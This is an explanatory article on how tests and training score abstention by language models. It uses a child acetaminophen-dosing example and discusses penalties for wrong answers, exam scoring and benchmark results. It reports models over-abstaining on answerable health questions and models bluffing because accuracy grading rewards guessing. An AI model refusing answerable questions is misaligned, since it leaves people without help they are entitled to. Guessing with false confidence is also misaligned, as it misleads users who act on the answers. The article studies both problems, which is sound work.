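# Scoring "I don't know": rewarding abstention in safety-critical question answering

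## What it means for a model to abstain or defer

A model abstains when it declines to give the requested answer because it does not know it or the evidence is too weak. It defers when it abstains and passes the question on, for example to a clinician. Large language models will otherwise produce a fluent answer to almost any question, even when they lack the information to get it right. Abstaining and deferring matter most in fields such as medicine and law, where people act on the answers and a wrong one can harm them. Developers have some control over how often models abstain, because the way tests and training score each kind of reply affects whether guessing is worthwhile.

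Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much children's acetaminophen syrup to give a child with a fever. The bottle has the standard strength, 160 mg in 5 mL. The parent mentions neither the child's weight nor the child's age. MedlinePlus' *Acetaminophen dosing for children*, a US government page for parents, lists single doses of this syrup that run from 5 mL for a child of 24 to 35 pounds up to 20 mL for a child of 96 pounds or more, so the missing weight can change the answer fourfold. A model could reply in at least five ways:

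- "Give 7.5 mL every four to six hours."
- "I don't know."
- "How much does your child weigh?"
- "A pharmacist can work out the dose. Please call one before you give any."
- "The usual dose is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. I can't turn that into millilitres without your child's weight."

The first reply is correct for a child of 16 to 21 kg, but the model has assumed that weight without telling the parent. The dose contains 240 mg, and *Acetaminophen and ibuprofen dose recommendations*, from the Canadian children's health site AboutKidsHealth, gives a range of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram. An 11 kg toddler would get about 22 mg per kilogram, well above the range, and a 30 kg child would get 8, below it. The parent can't tell from the reply which case applies. Dosing errors are common even without a chatbot, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever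 and Pain in Children* (2021) lists wrong doses as one of the biggest problems parents have with the drug.

A bare "I don't know" avoids the overdose but leaves the parent without a dose. A clarifying question asks for the missing information before answering, so the parent gets an exact dose after one more message. Deferral requires the parent to make a phone call, which is appropriate for some children. MedlinePlus tells parents to check with a health care provider before giving acetaminophen to a child under two, and the Academy wants a baby who has a fever in the first 12 weeks of life seen in a health care setting.

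The last reply gives everything the evidence supports and nothing more. Its supported scope is what the available evidence (patient details, a record, retrieved documents) can establish. Here that includes the rule per kilogram and the interval between doses, but not a dose in millilitres. Sources differ slightly even on the general rule. MedlinePlus and the Academy set a maximum of four doses a day and AboutKidsHealth sets five, so a careful partial answer would probably give the lower limit.

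Suppose the parent now adds that the child is six years old. The Academy's instructions are to go by age when the weight is unknown, so the supported scope now includes a dose. A model that still declines to name one is over-abstaining, which means abstaining on a question it could have answered correctly from the information it had. Over-abstention also occurs with real health questions. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, a study of how models interpret the words doctors use for risk, found that models often declined to put a number on such words, although patients prefer numbers. The models declined more often when the question sounded anxious, and anxious patients are more likely to look online.

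Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining, and it varies widely between models. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites a test of 250 image-based neurosurgery board questions on which one model declined 102, a coverage of 59%, while another attempted them all.

Hedging is easy to confuse with abstention, but a hedged reply still gives the requested answer and adds doubt or a disclaimer, as in "Give 7.5 mL, but every child is different, so check with a doctor." The dose still depends on an assumed weight, and a tired parent may well read the number and skip the rest. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* graded 908 model responses to patients' questions on a five-point scale from "no disclaimer" to urgent referral. Such a scale measures the caution around an answer but not whether the evidence supported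 it.

Researchers define abstention differently, which affects the abstention rates they publish. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, with "partial abstention" for replies that both decline and answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, also counts caveats and answers to only part of a question. The grading instructions in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) add requests for clarification. Under definitions this broad, every reply to the parent except the first could count as an abstention, and the hedged dose might too.

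Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object to this grouping in clinical settings because a single "abstain" label hides whether the model withheld a diagnosis for lack of one deciding fact or because the case needs a clinician. *EARS* (2026) similarly argues that in systems where one model coordinates several others, a model that abstains should signal why it stopped and what the coordinator can do next. A parent also needs to know why the model stopped and what to do next.

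### Refusing a harmful request

Models also decline to answer when a request is dangerous. If someone asked how much acetaminophen would injure a child, a model should refuse even if it knows the answer, and more information about the child would not change that. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, distinguishes uncertainty-driven from safety-driven abstention. The two kinds of reply can be worded almost identically ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), so a grader that looks only for refusal phrases will mix them up.

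The two behaviours also overlap inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find a target's phone number. The model cannot know the answer if the target is fictional, and should not give it if the target is real and sensitive. The other two versions are safe to answer. The researchers subtracted the model's internal activations on each answerable prompt from those on the matching refused prompt, which gave one "direction" for refusing from ignorance and another for refusing on safety grounds. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models (1 means identical directions).

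A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found partly shared directions for abstentions due to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and human values. So it seems quite possible that training a model to refuse harmful requests also changes how readily it abstains when it lacks knowledge. However, Son and colleagues' main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

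Some non-answers come from neither motive. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and route them to another model. A filter like this reacts to the topic, so the rerouting of a harmless health question is no evidence about what the model knew.

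### Three reasons to abstain

Wen and colleagues write the decision to abstain as a function of three scores, each between 0 and 1. The first, a(x), measures how answerable the question x is. The second, c(x, y), is the model's confidence in its draft answer y. The third, h, measures whether the question and answer fit human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains completely, and if all are 1, it answers. In between, the designer chooses how to combine them. Refusals of harmful requests fall under h, and the other two scores cover abstention for lack of evidence. But the function returns a single number, which doesn't identify the reason for abstaining, and what the model should reply depends on that reason.

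Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the company's researchers and getting three different dates, all wrong. The question was clear and had an answer, so asking the user to clarify would be pointless. The useful reply is "I don't know", ideally with a suggestion of where to look. In the parent's case, the missing fact might be the strength of an unfamiliar brand of syrup. The model should say that it doesn't know the strength and refer the parent to the label.

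Sometimes the question lacks a detail, as the parent's original question does. Kirichenko and colleagues give a similar example, in which a dog is prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but its weight isn't stated. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats a model that answers anyway as answering a different question from the one the user posed. "7.5 mL" is a good answer to "What is the dose for a child of 18 kg?", which the parent did not ask. The best reply here is a clarifying question, and the model can easily add the general rule. A bare "I don't know" is a poor reply because the user could supply the missing detail in a few seconds, and it is slightly untrue if the model knows the rule.

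A model may also need to abstain because the documents it was given don't contain the answer. Many deployed systems first retrieve documents and then have the model answer from those alone. Test sets for this typically pair a question with text that does not settle it. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that look answerable from a paragraph on the same topic but are not, and MuSiQue removed the paragraphs that supported the answer. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot for a child's dose, and the only leaflet it retrieves covers adult tablets. The model has very likely learned the rule of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram in training, and an answer based on it would probably be right, but a pharmacist could not verify that answer from the leaflet. The model should name the leaflet, state that it does not cover children, and pass the question on or search again. Asking for the child's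 weight would only waste the parent's time, since the leaflet gives no dose for children of any weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues also test questions with false premises, questions of personal opinion and questions that nobody can yet answer. For the last group, asking the user to clarify or referring them to an expert will not produce an answer, so the honest reply is that none is known.

### What a grader has to tell apart

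A grader, whether a person or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers), must distinguish four outcomes. If the parent states a weight of 12 kg and the model replies "5 mL", it was right to answer. If it replies "10 mL" to the same question, or gives any figure when it has neither weight nor age, it was wrong to answer. If it withholds a figure because it has neither weight nor age, it was right to abstain. If it withholds a figure when it has the weight, it was wrong to abstain.

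*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) uses the medical term "premature closure" for committing to an answer when it would have been safer to clarify, abstain, escalate or refuse. In the paper's open-ended health questions, premature closure was most common when context was missing and nothing looked dangerous. The parent's question fits that description fairly well.

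Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so every outcome except the first scores zero. To see how much this hides, suppose the same model takes a 100-question test at three settings. Of the questions, 80 can be answered from the information given and 20 cannot.

| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
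| Never abstains | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 60% | 67% |
| Abstains readily | 45 | 2 | 33 | 20 | 45% | 47% |

Ranking by accuracy ties the first two settings, although one gives 40 wrong answers and the other 7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. As a remedy, they and others discuss penalizing wrong answers, in which case the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

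The fourth outcome is hard to grade because the grader has to know what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. At the middle setting, the model abstained on 15 answerable questions, and a grader working only from the labels would mark all 15 as wrong to abstain. But the first row shows that the model got 20 answerable questions wrong when it had to guess, and all 15 were among those 20, so abstaining lost no correct answers. At the third setting, the model abstained on 33 answerable questions, of which it would have answered 18 wrong and 15 correctly. Only the 15 it would have answered correctly are over-abstention in the strict sense.

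Published metrics handle this differently. Kirichenko and colleagues compute abstention recall over the questions labelled unanswerable, which gives the middle setting 18 out of 20, or 90%. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, on the view that the model should have abstained there too, which gives 18 out of 25, or 72%. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall on either formula. This is a good reason to test for missed and unnecessary abstentions together, as *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks, does with paired cases.

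Rewarding models for abstaining may prevent harmful guesses, such as a dose calculated for a child the model made up. It may also teach them to withhold useful answers, such as the 15 correct ones that are lost in the bottom row.

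## How the penalty for a wrong answer decides when guessing pays

A model that is unsure of its best answer can give it or abstain. Which choice scores better on average depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how many points a wrong answer loses.

Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the model gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score from answering is

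p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A test designer who chooses the threshold first can then calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score from an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

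At the threshold, the odds of being right are L to 1. With a penalty of 3, a model needs three correct answers to make up for each wrong one. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and others at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for tests of language models. It misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3; a penalty of 2 would give a threshold of two thirds.

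The penalty also changes which model looks best. These are the scores of the model from the 100-question example above, at its three settings:

| Setting | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 53 | 39 | −3 |
| Abstains readily | 45 | 43 | 39 | 27 |

Moving from the middle setting to the bottom one loses 15 correct answers and avoids 5 wrong ones. This raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than three points.

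### Why abstaining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove this in Observation 1 of the preprint for graders that score every reply 1 or 0 and always score abstentions 0. The model is given these rules but not told which answer earns the point.

By assumption, at least one of the plausible answers earns the point. There are finitely many of them, so the model can't consistently assign them all zero probability of being right. At least one answer therefore has a probability above zero, and its expected score equals that probability. Abstaining has an expected score of 0, so it is worse than giving that answer.

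When a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score even if its chance of being right is tiny. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can expect 1/365 of a point from naming a random date. Over 3,650 such questions, it would gain about ten points and lose none for its roughly 3,640 wrong answers. Letting the model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive, according to the OpenAI preprint, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

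The result depends on the assumption that some answer earns the point. A few tests include questions whose answer key says that nobody can tell, and an abstention can score 1 on those. The result also concerns the strategy that maximizes the score, so a model trained towards some other goal may still abstain.

### Paying for abstentions instead

A designer who dislikes negative marks can get the same behaviour by giving partial credit for abstaining. If correct answers, abstentions and errors score 1, 0 and −L, adding L to each score and then dividing by 1 + L gives 1, L/(1 + L) and 0, so an abstention earns t. With L = 3, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0.

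Adding a constant and dividing by a positive number can't change which choice has the higher expected score, so the model should answer the same questions as before. But if L differs between questions, rescaling each one changes how much it counts towards the total. On the original scale, a correct answer scores 10 points more than a wrong one when L = 9, but only 2 points more when L = 1. After rescaling, the difference is 1 point in both cases.

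Chow derived this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which also relates a system's error rate to the share of cases it rejects. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, so the system should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. In the notation used here, c is 1/(1 + L).

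*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if c is 0.2, the system needs to determine only whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore apply the rule without a precise confidence estimate, provided it places the probability on the right side of the threshold. Mistakes about the side lose many points when the penalty is high. Under L = 9, a model that estimates a 95% chance that its answer is right will give the answer, but if the true chance is 80%, it will lose a point on average.

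### When deferring has a cost

So far abstaining has cost nothing. A deferral usually costs something, because the user has to wait and a clinician has to spend time on the question. Call this cost d, measured in the same points, so that a deferral scores −d. Answering now pays when p(1 + L) − L is greater than −d, which gives

p > (L − d)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and d = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. An answer that is 85% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.5, which is better than the −1 for deferring. If d is as large as L, deferring scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model should always answer.

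It makes sense to treat d as the harm from deferring minus the benefit. For example, a parent may be able to supply the child's weight in one more message. If the model then gives the right dose for certain, and the extra message loses 0.1 points, asking scores 0.9, so d is −0.9. With L = 9, answering immediately is better only when p is above 0.99. Deferring to a pharmacist who answers the phone and knows the answer may also have a negative d, so the model should be more reluctant to guess than the plain threshold implies. Deferring to a clinic with a three-week wait probably has a large positive d.

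### The same dose at different stakes

Now suppose a babysitter asks for the dose but knows neither the child's weight nor age, so a clarifying question won't help. The model estimates from the child's clothes size that 7.5 mL has a 0.85 probability of being right. It could defer by telling the babysitter to call the parents, or a nurse line if the parents can't be reached. The values of L and d below are invented to show how the decision depends on them.

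| What the babysitter needs | L | d | Threshold | Better reply at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To know whether a nearly empty bottle holds one dose | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Answer |
| To give one dose, with the parents a phone call away | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | Defer |
| To give one dose, with the parents on a flight and a long wait for the nurse line | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | Answer |
| To repeat the dose all night, with the same wait | 49 | 1 | 0.96 | Defer |

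The question, the evidence and the model's confidence are the same in all four rows. A threshold of 0.5 would suit the first babysitter but be dangerous for the last. With a threshold of 0.96, the model would refer someone who only wants to check a bottle to a nurse line.

The third row's result is a little uncomfortable, because the model becomes more willing to guess when help is hard to reach. The arithmetic is right for those numbers, but a lack of help may also raise L, since nobody is there to catch a mistake. If L rises to 19 while d stays at 1, the threshold returns to 0.9.

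Even a single question may not have a single L, because 7.5 mL could turn out to be a weak dose or an overdose. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a weak dose and 19 for an overdose. The expected score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 1, or 0.7, if every error would be a weak dose, and 0.85 − 0.15 × 19, or −2, if every error would be an overdose. Abstaining is better once overdoses make up more than about a quarter of the likely errors. The OpenAI preprint acknowledges that its framework does not distinguish errors of different sizes.

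The preprint also accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating a threshold and the matching penalty in each test question, which makes the test an open rubric (one in which the model is given the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions). The particular thresholds can then be fairly arbitrary. If the penalty is hidden, no single model does best at every value unless it is always correct, as the scores of the three settings above show. A model given the penalty could in principle use the middle setting at L = 1 and the bottom one at L = 9, though whether models do adjust in this way is an empirical question.

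### What exams for people show

Examiners have used such penalties on people for decades. The OpenAI preprint lists examples including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's AMC tests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE in the United States. Many exams set the penalty by a "correction for guessing". *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, gives the usual formula, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of incorrect options per question and subtracts the result from the number of correct answers. On a question with four options, each error loses 1/3 of a point. Someone who guesses blindly on four such questions gets, on average, one right and three wrong, for a score of zero.

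Putting L = 1/3 into the threshold formula gives 0.25, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. With k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) likewise sets the threshold at the chance of a blind guess. Such a penalty means blind guessing gains nothing on average, but it never makes abstaining the better choice. A student who can rule out one of the four options has a 1/3 chance with the rest, and expects to score 1/9 of a point more by guessing than by leaving the question blank. With a penalty of 9, however, leaving a question blank can save many points.

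Dutch medical schools used this kind of scoring in their progress test, a graduation-level test that students in every year sit four times a year. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* reports penalties ranging from 1 point on two-option questions to 0.25 on five-option ones. Students could choose a question mark for "I don't know" and score zero. First-year students can't be expected to know most of the material, and *The progress test of medicine* defends the question mark because students should learn that they cannot know everything. But when the Dutch examiners asked students to mark their best guess as well, students turned out to have partial knowledge that the question mark had hidden.

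The main objection is that negative marking measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) tested this with 337 Dutch radiology residents in *The don't know option in progress testing*. Each resident took a randomly assigned half of a true/false test with a "don't know" option and a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, then the other half with neither. The unpenalized score, used as a measure of knowledge, explained 27% of the variance in penalized scores beyond what training length, gender and group explained. How often residents chose "don't know", together with the way its effect differed by gender, explained another 8%. Residents who chose it more often scored lower than equally knowledgeable colleagues, and the loss was greater for those who knew more.

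That is decent evidence for the objection, although the researchers inferred risk avoidance from the use of "don't know" rather than measuring it directly. A much larger study mostly supports the objection too. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,914 students' results on the Dutch schools' old test and on the adaptive test that replaced it, which had no question mark option. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one.

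On a 200-question true/false test that deducts one point for each wrong answer, a student with 100 correct answers and 100 blanks gets the same score as one with 150 correct and 50 wrong. If blanks were not allowed and the first student guessed blindly on those 100 questions, they would get about 50 more right and the two students would still be level. The first student can be expected to finish ahead only if they had partial knowledge of some of the questions they left blank.

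The effect was strongest in the first year and about half as large by the fifth. It mostly reversed within the subgroups of fifth-year students that van Wijk and colleagues identified, perhaps because some older students had learned to use the question mark tactically. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as whether students could go back to earlier questions, which may have affected the results.

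Willingness to guess may also differ between men and women. In the experiment in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for errors, but when there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men with equal knowledge and confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* reported in 2020 that dropping penalties from Chile's national university entrance exam reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions and narrowed gaps in scores, mainly among strong candidates. Ravesloot and colleagues, however, found no net disadvantage for the women in their study, who chose "don't know" slightly more often than men but made better use of it.

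Defenders of negative marking have two good replies. First, penalized scores can be more reliable because they contain less lucky guessing. In the radiology study, average reliability (on a scale where 1 means no random error) was 0.74 with the penalty and 0.62 without it, and in nine of ten comparisons the unpenalized test would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be as reliable. *The progress test of medicine* cites earlier studies with conflicting results, so this advantage may depend on the test. Defenders also argue that knowing when to stop is part of a doctor's job, so a test of future doctors should measure it. Van Wijk and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose of the exam, and recommend clearer guidance and training for students if a school keeps the penalty.

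The second reply seems stronger for language models than for students, since users need to know whether a model answers when it shouldn't. The objection still applies, because two models with the same knowledge can get different penalized scores if one answers more readily. But it is easier to deal with for models. A tester can run the same model on the same questions with and without the option to abstain, and see how it would have answered the questions it abstained on.

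### Asking for a probability instead

Some medical exams let students express doubt without leaving a blank. Under certainty-based marking, students answer every question and rate their certainty as 1, 2 or 3. A correct answer earns that many marks, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6 marks respectively. Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* reports on its use in 17 exams at University College London, each with more than 300 students.

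The expected marks are p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 2 beats level 1 once p is above 2/3, and level 3 beats level 2 once p is above 0.8. At p = 0.75, a student expects 0.75 marks from level 1, 1 mark from level 2 and 0.75 from level 3. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, calls the scheme "proper" because students can't expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence. Van Wijk and colleagues cite evidence that risk-averse students still understate their certainty on questions they are very likely to get right.

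A tester can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. A scoring rule is proper if stating the honest probability earns the highest score on average, but an improper rule is easy to write by mistake. Suppose a model states a probability r that its answer is correct, and earns r points if it is and 1 − r if it isn't. A model whose answer is 70% likely to be right would average 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.7 for saying 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

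The Brier score fixes this by squaring the error. In its reward form, a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one scores 1 − r². The same model's expected reward is now 0.79 if it outputs 70%, 0.75 if it outputs 50% and 0.70 if it outputs 100%. For any true probability p, the expected reward is highest at r = p.

Under the Brier score alone, a model that always gave a wrong answer and put its probability of being correct at zero would get full marks. The tester therefore needs to reward correct answers as well as accurate probabilities, and random thresholds can do both. For each question, the tester draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. The model answers whenever its stated probability r is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer scores r + (1 − r²)/2 and a wrong one scores (1 − r²)/2. Doubling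 these scores gives the Brier reward plus one point for being correct. A test with many stated thresholds can therefore reward nearly the same thing as a test that asks for probabilities.

An honest probability still doesn't tell the babysitter whether to give the medicine. "7.5 mL, 85% likely to be right" is good enough if the babysitter will check it against the bottle, but not if they will rely on it to dose a child all night. The decision depends on L and d, and the scoring rule doesn't include their values for the babysitter's situation. If the model shows the probability, the babysitter has to supply those values and may not know how dangerous an overdose is. If the service that runs the model applies its own threshold, the babysitter sees either a dose or a deferral, and the service has to judge the stakes from what the babysitter has typed.

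## What current benchmarks give for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give nothing for it. In their *Nature* article of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives even minimal credit for uncertainty. The 2025 OpenAI preprint contains an earlier version of the survey, which lists how each benchmark works out its main score:

| Benchmark | Subject | Scoring method | Credit for "I don't know" |
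|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Graduate-level questions in 14 subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
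| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Check by a program | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | Tests run on the new code | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Judge model with a ten-point scale | Partial |

Even on WildBench, the preprint warns, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

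Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question or leaving out a doubtful detail. If a test included the parent's question about syrup without the child's weight, and the answer key was "7.5 mL", a model that asked for the weight or gave the rule per kilogram would score zero. A model that assumed a weight of 18 kg without saying so and answered 7.5 mL would get full marks.

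How much a model gains by guessing depends on the benchmark's format. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that knows 600 answers out of 1,000 and guesses blindly at the rest will get about 640 right, and it loses no points for the 360 it gets wrong. On SWE-bench, a wild guess at a software fix will almost never pass the tests, so bluffing gains very little, but it can't lose points either. Judge models further reward bluffing because, according to the preprint, they occasionally accept a wrong answer as correct.

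### Why models have so much to guess about

This would matter less if models knew nearly everything people ask them. Kalai and colleagues argue that they can't, because of how pretraining works. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. But no pattern would let a model work out a stranger's birthday, so it can learn the date only from a document that states it.

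The preprint derives a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear exactly once, a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The bound builds on an old statistical result that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of birthdays appear once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays that could come up are probably missing from the training data. The base model has learned to state birthdays, and for the people whose birthdays are missing, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

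The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. It uses a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, sorted by whether the model gives each one a probability above a cutoff. It shows that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of missorting statements, though the bound is loose if there are few possible errors for each truth or if the model's probabilities fit its training data badly. Nobody can tell true birthdays from false ones without having seen the true ones, so a base model will get some wrong even if its training documents contain no mistakes.

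A base model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be useless for predicting text. Later training can teach it to abstain when it lacks the facts, which is why OpenAI's blog post on the research says hallucinations are not inevitable. The post adds that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

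### Two models on SimpleQA

During later training, benchmark scoring can discourage developers from teaching a model to abstain. The *Nature* article illustrates this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The scores below are points per 100 questions, and the last four rows are calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
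| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 57% | 79% |
| Score at L = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score at L = 0.5 | 5.6 | −17.8 |
| Score at L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini first. But compared with GPT-5-mini, it gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions and only 4.6 more correct ones, or about 12 extra errors for each extra correct answer. The two models tie when

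16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L

which gives an L of about 0.08. Any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead. By the threshold formula, a penalty of 0.08 would suit someone willing to act on an answer with less than an 8% chance of being right, and it is hard to think of a medical or legal question like that.

When a wrong answer loses a full point, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both score below 0, the score of a program that answers "I don't know" to every question. GPT-5-mini beats that program only when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below about 0.77, and o4-mini only when L is below about 0.27.

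OpenAI's September 2025 blog post gives slightly different figures: 22% right and 26% wrong for the newer model, and 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini. With these, the newer model overtakes o4-mini at a penalty of about 0.04, and at L = 1 it scores −4 to o4-mini's −51. The crossing point varies between runs, but in both it is far below any penalty a careful user would choose.

The comparison is better evidence about scoring than about current models. Both models are small and more than a year old, and according to the blog post, some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, which leaves them little to guess at. The comparison also suggests that accuracy leaderboards don't fully control what developers do, since OpenAI released a model that left more than half of these questions unanswered, which slightly lowered its accuracy.

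### What OpenAI says it prefers

OpenAI's stated preference differs from the ranking by accuracy. OpenAI wrote in a September 2025 blog post that errors are worse than abstentions. It added that under its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it intends its models to behave, it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Another value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions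 and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the preference for no answer over a confident wrong one probably remains.

The five values can conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. A parent who asks for a dose wants a number, so faithfulness to that wish favours giving one, while minimizing harm may favour withholding it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For abstention, a difficult case would be an answer that is 85% likely to be right, like the babysitter's 7.5 mL.

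Ranking errors below abstentions also requires only that the penalty, L, be greater than zero. A penalty of 0.05 would meet that requirement, but on the *Nature* article's figures o4-mini, which is wrong on three-quarters of the questions, would still beat GPT-5-mini. A developer could therefore hold OpenAI's stated preference and still choose o4-mini.

### Scores that already subtract errors

Some published scores do penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, include a net score for factual questions, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so the penalty L is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5.

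Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses the same penalty in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The questions cover health and law as well as business, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Like Kalai and colleagues, who make a similar argument, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark because they think popular accuracy-based tests are probably a key reason why leading models still struggle to produce reliable facts.

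Net scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, but Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of the questions answered correctly.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions the model did not answer correctly. If c is the percentage correct and w the percentage wrong, then

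c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c)

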